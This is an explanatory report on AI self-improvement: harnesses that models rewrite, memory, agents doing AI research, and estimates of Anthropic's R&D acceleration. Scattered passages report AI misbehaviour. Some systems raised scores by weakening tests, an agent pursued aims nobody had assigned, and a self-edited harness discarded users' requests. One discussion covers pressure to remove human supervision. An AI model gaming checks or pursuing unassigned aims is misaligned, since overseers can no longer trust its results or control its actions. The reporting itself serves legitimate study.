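Experts often reject work that passes automatic checks. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a METR finding that many code changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests weren't good enough to merge into the real project. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its freelance benchmark, the Remote Labor Index, but concluded that the benchmark needs human judges.

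A model can also have a high average grade but a low acceptance rate. If it meets each of 20 independent requirements 95% of the time, it meets all 20 only 36% of the time. This is partly why a model could average 82% on Epoch AI's staff work without reaching the employee standard on any task.

AI models are quickly getting better at work that experts judge. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% of projects in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. This is strong evidence that models can improve even where a program can't grade them. But it doesn't settle whether training on checkable tasks improves this kind of work, because the companies may have trained their models on similar projects.

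Pass-or-fail judgements can also hide progress. The LessWrong post describes how 12 models, released over several years, tried to reproduce a published AI safety experiment. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, but the number of the 14 requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The post argues that early attempts were so bad that the task would have looked impossible to check, and that today's "uncheckable" tasks may also prove checkable. This is plausible for tasks where people know what a good result looks like, but less convincing for choosing a research question, because the 14 requirements came from an experiment that somebody had already thought of and carried out.

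### What strong transfer would look like

A convincing experiment would train two copies of a capable model. One would practise only on tasks with automatic checkers, and the other would get the same amount of direct training on open-ended work. Both would then do unfamiliar projects lasting several days, and experts who didn't know which copy had done the work would decide whether to accept it. Transfer would be strong if the first copy gained nearly as much as the second, and kept gaining as its scores on checkable tasks went up. If the first copy's acceptance rate flattened while those scores kept rising, Ord would be right.

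The projects would have to resemble real work more than benchmarks do. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what AI does in practice, because they favour tasks that people can specify precisely and grade automatically.

Existing studies have parts of this design. Yin and colleagues matched the amount of training, but they tested small models on single replies and used other models to judge the replies. Ritchie and colleagues used long tasks, but programs graded the results. The Remote Labor Index has human judges and real projects, but no control over how companies trained the models. The best available estimate is therefore that training on mathematics improves small models' conversation roughly 40% to 70% as much as training on conversation directly would. No comparable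 figure exists for research judgement.

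## Does running a model in a loop with tools and memory make it an independent worker?

Training changes the model itself, but a developer can also leave the model alone and change the software around it so that the model can take actions, see the results and keep notes. People argued about whether AI should work this way long before anyone could make it work well, and the systems of 2026 tested their arguments.

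### Tools, agents and services

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that powerful AI should work like Google Maps. He described two kinds of AI that both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. A "tool" then shows the result to a person, while an "agent" carries out the action. Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky thought tools would be far safer, and that programmers could nearly always leave out the step where the software acts. (His "tool" is narrower than a search tool, which may take thousands of actions on the way to an answer.)

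Programmers can still separate the calculation from the action. A model only produces text, so if it writes a command, the harness can either run it or ask a person to approve it. But the calculation often depends on the action. In the speed request, the model can't work out the fastest version of the routine in advance, because it needs the results of its last attempt. Karnofsky allowed for this by letting a tool request more data, but waiting for a person is slow. If a timing run takes 10 seconds and approving it takes 50, the loop tests 480 versions in an eight-hour day, and even an infinitely fast computer would raise that only to 576. Without approvals, the loop could run day and night and test 8,640 versions every 24 hours.

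The economic half of Gwern Branwen's argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is that as the machine's part of a job gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay, so the pressure to remove the person grows. Branwen's example is chess played by teams of people and programs. At first the people chose most of the moves, later they picked from the program's suggestions, and eventually they did little more than prepare openings.

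Coding agents have developed as Branwen predicted. But the pressure to remove human supervision is weaker where mistakes are expensive and hard to notice, because an unsupervised agent's mistakes can cost more than the supervisor's time.

Branwen also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose what to try next, which data to learn from and how long to think should learn more than one with a fixed set of examples. The Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies the same idea to language models, so this prediction has held up well too. But the way a system learns doesn't determine how people use it once it is trained. OpenAI's model worked alone as an agent on each of the October problems, then delivered a manuscript for people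 to read, much as Karnofsky's tool would.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, doubted that anyone needs a general agent. He argued that general ability could come from a growing collection of AI services, each with a bounded task such as translation. One service would develop new ones. AI would still speed up its own improvement, but this would happen across a whole system of research and development, and no single agent would have to rewrite itself. Instead of an AI employee, the software company might use one service to monitor its pages, another to find slow routines, a third to rewrite them and a fourth to test the results, and still get much of an employee's output.

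Clark's newsletter *Import AI* (2026) credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first arrive as many services. Google's Teamwork system, which gives each agent only the files and tools it needs, looks a lot like that. But a few general models now do work that many of Drexler's readers expected would require a separate system for each task. In a later post, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler accepts that language models are powerful general interfaces but points out that coordinating tools is itself a task, so his argument doesn't depend on how general any one tool is.

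That works if somebody can specify the coordination. In the year-long job, coordination includes deciding whether a faster page matters more than fewer crashes, and Drexler leaves such choices to people. His model is therefore a better account of how a company could manage without an autonomous employee than of how to build one.

### What a harness adds

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides a harness into four parts. Suppose the company asks an agent why one of its pages is slow. The first part assembles what the model reads, including the instructions, recent results and notes from earlier sessions. When the model replies with a command, the second part runs it and returns the output. The third part sets limits, interrupts the agent if it keeps repeating a failed command, and can give a piece of the job to another copy of the model. When the model tries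 to finish, the fourth part runs the tests and sends any failures back for another attempt.

These parts can matter a great deal. Shah and Kathrotia report that tokens used per solved task can vary tenfold between harnesses. They also explain how to tell a harness's faults from a model's. If the model identifies the right repair but the editing tool rejects its format, the harness is at fault. If every tool works and the model still fails on every attempt, a better harness probably won't help.

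### Models that rewrote their own harnesses

Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, had four models improve their own harnesses while the models stayed the same. Each model started with a 49-line harness that could do little besides run commands. It attempted 60 tasks from five benchmarks, read the complete records, including the scores and the graders' output, and then edited the harness. After five rounds, each with new tasks, Xu tested the harnesses on tasks not used in any round.

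| Model | Starting harness | Harness built by engineers | Harness edited by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 59.6% | 60.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 54.3% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 54.8% | 37.2% |

The two stronger models gained about 5 points and scored as well as they had with the engineers' harnesses. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is the most reliable, because Xu ran the whole process three times and got similar scores. The process ended after a fixed number of rounds and left an ordinary program, 430 lines long in the first run. Karnofsky had suggested in 2012 that self-improvement could work like this, stopping after a set number of steps and producing a new tool.

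Nearly all of Sol's gain came from runs that had previously crashed or run out of time. On a search benchmark that Xu hadn't used in the editing rounds, Sol's success rate rose from 34% to 90%, mainly because the new harness shortened outputs that had been too long for the model to read. On four other new benchmarks, the average gain was only 1.6 points, which could be due to chance. So the harness mostly let Sol use abilities it already had. GLM-5.3's result is harder to explain this way, since more than half of its gain came from tasks it had previously finished with a wrong answer.

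The graders' scores guided the edits by showing which runs had failed. But Xu's system accepted any new version that ran, without checking whether it was better, so it kept harmful edits by GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna added code that deleted old messages to save space, including some that contained users' requests. Runs then got longer because the model lacked information it needed. Luna treated the extra length as pointless repetition and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Its final score was 9 points below its starting score.

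*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included the missing check by keeping an edit only if the agent did no worse on either of two sets of tasks and better on at least one. Scores improved for all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. The sizes of these gains are less reliable, because the same tasks helped choose the edits. Suppose a set has 40 tasks and the agent has an even chance of passing each one. Luck typically moves the score by about 8 percentage points, so the best of five useless edits will appear to add about 9 on average.

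Harness editing can be cheap when a good checker exists. Schmid describes an agent that worked on the harness for the model Kimi K3 for 17 hours, at a cost of about $50, and raised the score from 69 to 79 out of 89 tasks. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests the edited harnesses on hidden tasks, found that the strongest models can improve harnesses but that the gains depend on the task.

The agent also mustn't be able to change the checker. Shah and Kathrotia cite systems that raised their scores by weakening the tests, and others that improved on their practice tasks but hardly at all on different ones. This is a problem for the software company, which would need scored examples of maintaining software well for a year before it could improve a harness for that job in the same way.

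### What notes and long contexts supply

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. Suppose an agent reads and writes 2 million tokens each working day and its model can read 1 million at a time. After 250 working days, it has accumulated 500 million tokens of history, and only 0.2% of that fits. The harness has to select from this history or summarise it, and as Luna's case shows, it can discard something it should have kept.

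The usual solution is to keep notes. In February the agent might write in a file that a slow page exists for one important customer, and in September the harness can add that line to the model's context. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares several ways of doing this, including keeping the full history of earlier attempts, writing short lessons after each attempt, and saving procedures from successful attempts only.

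Notes work well for facts like the one about the customer. But the agent has to realise in February that the fact is worth recording, and later notice if it is no longer true. If an agent has a note not to trust a certain dashboard and somebody repairs the dashboard in May, an agent still following the note in September will ignore good data. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) says that stored experience can substantially improve agents' work, but that written memories can become outdated, repetitive or inconsistent as they accumulate.

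Notes are less useful for skills. An engineer who has investigated hundreds of alerts gets a feel for which ones matter but may not be able to put it in writing. Shah and Kathrotia cite experiments in which adding documentation to the context helped little when the agent lacked the necessary programming skill. Step-by-step advice could make results worse, because agents followed it too rigidly when a task was slightly different. Short rules about what not to do worked better.

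*PAST-Bench* (2026) compares agents with and without stored experience to test whether earlier tasks help them with later ones of the same kind. According to Schmid, turning memory on doesn't help in many of the benchmark's scenarios.

Changing a harness with experience is also a form of learning after training, and the evidence for it is more encouraging. Xu had two of the models edit their harnesses for two more rounds on an unfamiliar benchmark. On the benchmark's image tasks, Sol improved by 10 points and GLM-5.3-Flash by 17, mostly because they changed how their harnesses handled images. But Sol's average on the original five benchmarks fell by 2.7 points, and one of its new rules made a category of older tasks impossible. Xu had mixed some old tasks into the new rounds to prevent this, but the batch Sol read before adding the rule included none from that category.

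### Patel's argument about learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that models must be able to learn on the job before they can replace most workers. In an essay that December, he described a biologist who has to judge whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that classifying images is a standard problem. Patel replied that a lab doesn't have to build a special training process to teach a new employee its slides. He argued that most jobs involve many small skills like this, which differ between workplaces and change over time, so developers can't train a model for all of them in advance.

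One reply is that an AI worker doesn't have to do its own learning. Drexler pointed out in 2019 that a developer of self-driving cars can collect millions of miles of experience a day from its cars and use it to improve all of them. Similarly, a developer with agents at 10,000 companies could learn from 10,000 Decembers a year instead of one. This should work well for skills that many workplaces share. It works less well for the biologist's slides or the important customer's page, which an agent can learn about at only one workplace. Companies may also not want to share their data.

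A second reply is that notes and a long context are enough for many jobs. Companies already hire freelancers who know nothing about them, and these freelancers often do good work from a written brief. An agent with a year of well-kept notes would have more information about the company than most freelancers do. However, I found no direct comparison of such agents with freelancers, and the results on memory suggest that current agents often use stored information poorly.

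Patel now expects automated research to lead to general competence. This is compatible with his original argument, since AI researchers, human or artificial, may find a way to make models learn as people do. If they do, the ability will have come from better models or training methods, and running today's models in a longer loop won't have been enough.

### Starting work and choosing it

In 2025 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that earlier software was a tool but that "AI is work". O'Reilly (2025), in *Jet Planes for the Mind*, objected that software has done work for decades. Amazon's website compares products, calculates taxes, takes payments and sends instructions to warehouse robots and drivers by calling other programs. O'Reilly thought people were still using AI as a tool, since they started the work, supervised it and judged the result.

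The first of these is easy to change. A harness can start the agent every morning with the instruction to find something worth improving. The agent then begins a long series of steps without anyone typing a request, but the company still doesn't know whether it will pick anything worthwhile. The initiative that Narayanan advised people to develop also requires taste and judgement, which a timer doesn't provide.

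In July 2026, OpenAI agents assigned a test with a limited scope pursued aims nobody had given them, and METR later investigated their behaviour. A system given a limited task can therefore still act on aims of its own, even if nobody has judged it fit to choose its own work.

### Which parts of a job the loop supplies

| Part of the job | What the loop supplies | What still depends on the model or on people |
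|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | Tools, access and repeated attempts | Skill at each step |
| Starting | A timer or an alert | Knowing which problems matter |
| Checking | Existing tests, or a review by a fresh copy of the model | Judgement where no test exists |
| Remembering | Stored notes and records | Deciding what to record and noticing when it is out of date |
| Learning | Lasting changes to rules and tools | Skills that take practice |
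| Staying within limits | Restricted access and a budget | Setting the limits and reviewing what the agent does |

A better model could take over most of the right-hand column without any change to the loop. But people should still set the limits, as they do for human employees, because even a very capable agent shouldn't decide how much of the company's money it may spend or which risks the company accepts.

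With today's models, the software company could let an agent monitor its pages all year, fix the slow routines that its tests cover, and record its changes. Someone there would still have to read that record from time to time and decide whether the agent was working on the right things.

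## How much of AI research can AI systems do on their own?

Any argument about self-improvement depends on how well AI systems can do AI research. Parts of that research suit a search tool very well because a program can score the results, such as making training code faster, tuning a model's settings and lowering its error on a fixed test. Other parts are more like maintaining a company's software for a year. They include choosing a question, deciding what evidence would answer it, and dropping an approach that isn't working.

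Most projects involve both search-like work and judgment. Suppose a researcher suspects that removing near-duplicate web pages from the training data would improve a model. Writing the filter and testing it is search-like work, because the test gives a score. But the researcher also has to decide whether duplicates are worth investigating, and whether a small gain on a small model justifies a test on a large one, which takes much more compute.

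### Improving a score

Agents already beat people at some search-like work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several examples, including a contest to train a small language model quickly, in which agents passed the human baseline.

Anthropic's 800-hour experiment, on the same list, tested whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. At worst, the strong model is expected to do only as well as its weak supervisor, and at best, as well as if it had learned from correct answers. If those two scores were 60% and 80%, closing a quarter of the gap would mean reaching 65%. Anthropic reports that two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% at a computing cost of about $18,000, or some $22 per hour of agent work.

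If the two researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents spent ten times as many hours on the problem, so the result reflects how much time agents can put in as well as how good they are. The winning method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. This is a common risk with search, because a method chosen for its results on a test can fit that test better than the problem the test represents.

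Anthropic describes the experiment as open-ended research, while Kirgis and colleagues class it as a task with an automatic checker. Both descriptions are partly right, because the agents could try any method but always had a score to improve.

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a newer test that covers much more of the research process. Scale AI, a company that sells training data, collected its 45 tasks with the help of about 60 AI researchers. The tasks cover ten areas, such as choosing training data, designing models and making them more efficient to run. The agent starts with a working baseline and gets up to 12 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. It can check its progress any number of times, but its final score comes from a hidden test. The score is the percentage of the gap between the baseline and a perfect result that the agent closes. In one task, the baseline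 solves 11% of problems. An agent that raises this to 74% has gained 63 of the 89 missing percentage points, so it scores 71%.

GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 13 models, closing 29.7% of the gap on average, and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On tasks about pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, no model closed more than 6.2% of the gap on average. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement hasn't arrived.

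These percentages make the agents look worse than they are. A perfect result can be impossible, especially when it means predicting text without any error, since the writer could always have chosen a different word. If an agent lowers a baseline's error from 3.3 to 3.1, it has closed only 6% of the gap to zero, but a developer might be delighted. Scale also accepted only tasks that the best models still found hard. The score averages three attempts, including any that made things worse. If two attempts close 60% of the gap and a third scores −30%, the average is 30%, but a developer would keep one of the good versions. Yi and Gosai give no human scores, so we don't know whether 29.7% is better or worse than a good researcher would do in the same 12 hours.

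The agents failed by stopping early, testing the wrong ideas and taking shortcuts. Testing the wrong ideas matters more when each test takes longer. Karpathy's autoresearch loop ran about 700 short experiments to find 20 useful changes. If an experiment takes an hour, an agent on RSI Bench can run only 12, so it needs good judgement about which ones to run, even when the score is perfectly clear. The models are improving quickly, though. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 24.9% of the gap.

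### Answering an open question

On RSI Bench, the agent always knows which number to improve. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that includes deciding what would count as a good answer, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They took research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but weren't yet public. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions without access to the papers, and the original authors graded the results as if reviewing for the conference.

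Sending AI-written papers to ordinary reviewers would have been simpler but less reliable. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results showed that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company can also submit many papers and announce only those that are accepted. The original authors, by contrast, had spent months on their questions, so they could tell whether an agent had made progress.

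One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing the numbers inside the model. The other was how to build an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data, such as hospital records. The alarm had to go off when a model's accuracy fell but not when the data changed harmlessly, and it had to work without access to any correct answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, a separate allowance for experiments, and full access to the web.

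The agents handled all of the engineering. They read the literature, repaired rented computers that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in to fix a fault in the harness, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to do worse, predicting that they would hit errors they couldn't resolve.

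The research was much worse. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper got a 2 and the alarm paper a 1, both clear rejections. The agent working on the alarm considered six approaches and ruled them all out in the first 14 hours. It had over 100 hours left, but instead of looking for a seventh, it argued that a model's internal workings can't provide a useful signal. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called the leap from a few failed attempts to a general impossibility a "proof by example" fallacy. The other agent had set aside 42 hours to explore different methods, but it got some encouraging results from the first one and stopped exploring after five hours.

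Both agents had help from AI reviewers, and in about 15 rounds the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. These reviews mentioned many of the faults that the human experts later found most damaging, but listed them among lots of minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They could have started again with a fresh copy of the model that knew nothing about the failed approach, but they didn't. So a better checker might not have been enough, because they already had a fairly critical one and made poor use of it. (Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.)

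The agents also managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both papers broke the page limit. But Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or invented results to make their papers look better. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

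Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, as they point out. Because a different harness might have helped, the researchers repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. This agent improved on the first by finding real-world data to work with. But it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. It made no new contribution either.

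The models are a more serious limitation, because Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol were no longer the best by December. Even in the summer, Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had limited what it could do in frontier AI research. Newer models would probably write better papers. But Epoch AI's November test of staff work found that newer models also reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts, and in December, Yi and Gosai's agents stopped early. The three groups found much the same weakness using different tasks, so it probably isn't caused by one particular harness.

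### Inside the AI companies

AI companies have far more evidence on this question than outsiders do, and most of what they publish concerns engineering. In May 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In April, it made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, so nobody would have made them without Claude.

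Claude's share of the research is harder to estimate. Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz quotes the forecast in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If Todd is right, people still lead most of the research today.

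OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the model doesn't mention this, which makes the claim hard to assess.

Data on everyday work inside OpenAI suggest that agents are much less reliable on longer tasks. From these data, Naam estimated an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes. If agents are equally likely to fail in every minute, they would complete about half of 50-minute tasks and a fifth of two-hour tasks. If the risk of failure falls as a task goes on (a Weibull shape parameter of 0.6), they would complete nearly half of two-hour tasks. On either assumption, an agent would be very unlikely to finish a month-long project alone. But a researcher could still save a lot of time by dividing the project into 20-minute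 pieces, giving most of them to agents and redoing the ones that fail.

### How much faster is a researcher?

Controlled trials give the lowest estimates. METR (2026) repeated its study of open-source developers with AI from late 2025. Developers from the original study, who had been 19% slower with AI, now took about 18% less time with it, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, which could easily be due to chance. METR thinks the true effect may be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment.

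Estimates for AI companies are higher. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, estimated that AI was speeding up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 times at the start of 2026. In March, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much.

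Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would be equally happy to trade all its AI assistance for technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considers this very unlikely, and Anthropic also expected the true figure to be somewhat below 4x. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. In that survey, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

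Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate productivity without relying on what people say about themselves. Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, and their code output rises by a factor M, a standard economic formula says that their research output rises by

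M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, research output rises by a factor of 2.83. This result hardly changes if coding substitutes for the rest of a researcher's work better or worse than the formula assumes. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the factor falls to about 2.3–2.7. Kwa estimates a factor of roughly 2.5.

How much AI has increased output depends heavily on whether a line of code is as useful as it used to be. AI often writes more lines to do the same thing. Kwa's rough central guess, based on an older METR trial, is that AI's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be. If so, real output has grown only 4.4 times, and researchers produce about twice as much as before. Some of the new code may also be barely useful, such as code for a neat chart of a project's tasks that nobody would have bothered to make by hand. Other METR staff disagree with Kwa's assumptions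 and conclusion.

| Estimate | What it measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trials with late-2025 AI | Time developers took per task | About 1.2x for returning developers, 1.04x for new ones |
| *My picture of the present in AI* (early 2026) | Speed of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.6x |
| Kwa (second quarter of 2026) | Research output, estimated from the amount of code | About 2.5x |
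| Anthropic's staff poll (March 2026) | Employees' own estimates of their output | 4x |

Making researchers 2.5 times as productive would make AI progress less than 2.5 times as fast, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites a formula in which the pace of research is proportional to researcher productivity to the power of 0.55 if computing power stays the same. By that formula, making researchers 2.83 times as productive would make research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would require researchers to be about 3.5 times as productive.

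### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The productivity estimates would matter less if outsiders could see whether Anthropic's models were improving faster. METR had a chance to check this between 12 August and 29 October 2026, when its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. It published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

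The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all the evidence, METR estimated a factor of 2 for well-specified tasks, but said 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and that METR got a higher figure because it included new unreleased models. Outsiders couldn't have found the higher figure from public models alone. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October.

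The estimate depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. The first is that Anthropic's early scores may have understated its progress at the time. For example, if the index used to rise 10 points a year and now rises 19, the ratio is 1.9, but if the company's earlier models were really improving by 13.6 points a year, the ratio would be only 1.4. The second is that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

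METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Its very uncertain guess is that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, this means that if Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, it would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI. METR thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

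This help was mainly assistance to human researchers rather than fully autonomous work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The low pre-training scores on RSI Bench also suggest this.

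In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. The formula Kwa cites supports that decision, since it implies that a 12-fold increase in productivity would make research almost four times as fast, which is outside the range METR considers likely.

### The argument over the estimate

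Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the public report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Markus Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public got the verdict without the evidence. METR largely agrees, writing that the redactions make it hard for readers to reach their own conclusions. McCandlish replied that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster, increasing the risks METR is worried about. That is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but readers still can't easily check the estimate.

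The redactions most weaken the claim that AI caused the acceleration. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 at least describes how much the scores varied, but the 80% is a judgement that draws on evidence readers can't see. Faster progress could also have other explanations. In April, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures of AI capabilities and credited reasoning models, a new method that came mainly from human researchers. Those models first appeared in 2024, so they don't obviously explain a change in October 2025, but another new method could have had a similar effect.

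A second objection is that the acceleration shown by the index might apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and not to messier ones. METR itself warns of this, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. Naam's analysis suggests that this matters a great deal, because OpenAI's progress on real work was much slower than benchmarks implied. He used hardly any data from Anthropic, which hadn't published comparable figures, so his results don't directly contradict METR's. Both could be right if benchmark scores are rising quickly and everyday usefulness more slowly.

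METR's supporters can point out that it had little reason to exaggerate. It took no payment from Anthropic, though it did get free use of the company's models. According to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's conclusion is more convincing because its team changed their minds after seeing confidential evidence.

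Anthropic's public estimate was also lower than METR's. In August, the company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) adds that Anthropic had become less confident of this because some of its tests had become too easy to measure further improvement. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in a private version of the same report was a speedup of just below 2 times, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

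This counts against the suspicion that the acceleration is just marketing. But Anthropic also had reason to prefer a figure below 2, since its warning threshold is a doubling of its pace due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

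There is good evidence that progress on checkable tasks has sped up, though by how much is uncertain. Six months earlier, METR had found Anthropic's published case on automated research inadequate, so it wasn't inclined to take the company's word. The evidence on how much of the speedup AI caused is much weaker, and will remain so until someone else can see the data.

### Fast progress with little independent research

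Anthropic can be making progress twice as fast even if its models would write bad conference papers. One of its employees said that people now have the ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, with 60 spent on coding and running experiments and 40 on choosing the question and interpreting the results. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast and the researcher still does the second part without AI, the project takes 46 hours, and the researcher finishes more than twice as many projects.

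On these assumptions, the researcher could get at most 2.5 times as much done, because the 40 hours of judgement would remain even if coding took no time. But faster experiments also reduce the need for judgement. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to improve a model, and only one works. A good researcher finds it in two tries on average, while an agent that tries them in random order needs 5.5. If each try takes the researcher 20 hours and the agent 2 hours, the researcher finds the answer in 40 hours on average and the agent in 11, even though the agent has no judgement.

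Anthropic argues that most AI research can work like this. Major new ideas arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the open-ended skills they tested may not be the ones that limit AI progress. Their agents failed to write original conference papers, but a company may not need many such papers to improve its next model.

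The agent's extra tries matter more when each one is expensive. If a test uses $10,000 of computing, the agent's 5.5 random tries cost $55,000, and the researcher's two cost $20,000. An agent can also stop searching too early, as both agents did in the shadow evaluations, or search for the wrong thing. A company can let agents test hundreds of small changes overnight, but it can afford very few full-scale training runs, and someone has to decide which changes to include in them.

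## When would AI research done by AI keep speeding itself up?

An AI company that does research faster also uses up its easy improvements faster. Progress keeps accelerating only if better models add to research more quickly than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues built an economic model of these two effects that helps show where people disagree about an intelligence explosion.

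### Two feedback loops

The model is built from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If 1% more researchers make 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5.

Suppose a company's algorithmic efficiency is 100 and rises by 10 points a month, which is 10% growth. At 200, the company needs 20 points a month to keep growing at 10%. Its monthly gain depends partly on its past progress. Earlier discoveries can make new ones easier, but the company has also used up the most obvious ideas. If the elasticity of new improvements to past progress is 0.4, doubling efficiency raises the monthly gain from 10 points to about 13, and growth falls from 10% to 6.6%.

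Past progress would speed up growth on its own only if this elasticity were above 1. Economists have found it well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has taken more and more research. Studies of software and AI algorithms also suggest that past progress alone isn't enough.

AI adds another loop. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute, and a more capable model does more research. To get the strength of this loop, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities of its two steps. With outside inputs such as staff and chips fixed, progress accelerates if

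(effect of past progress) + (effect of capabilities on research × effect of efficiency on capabilities) > 1

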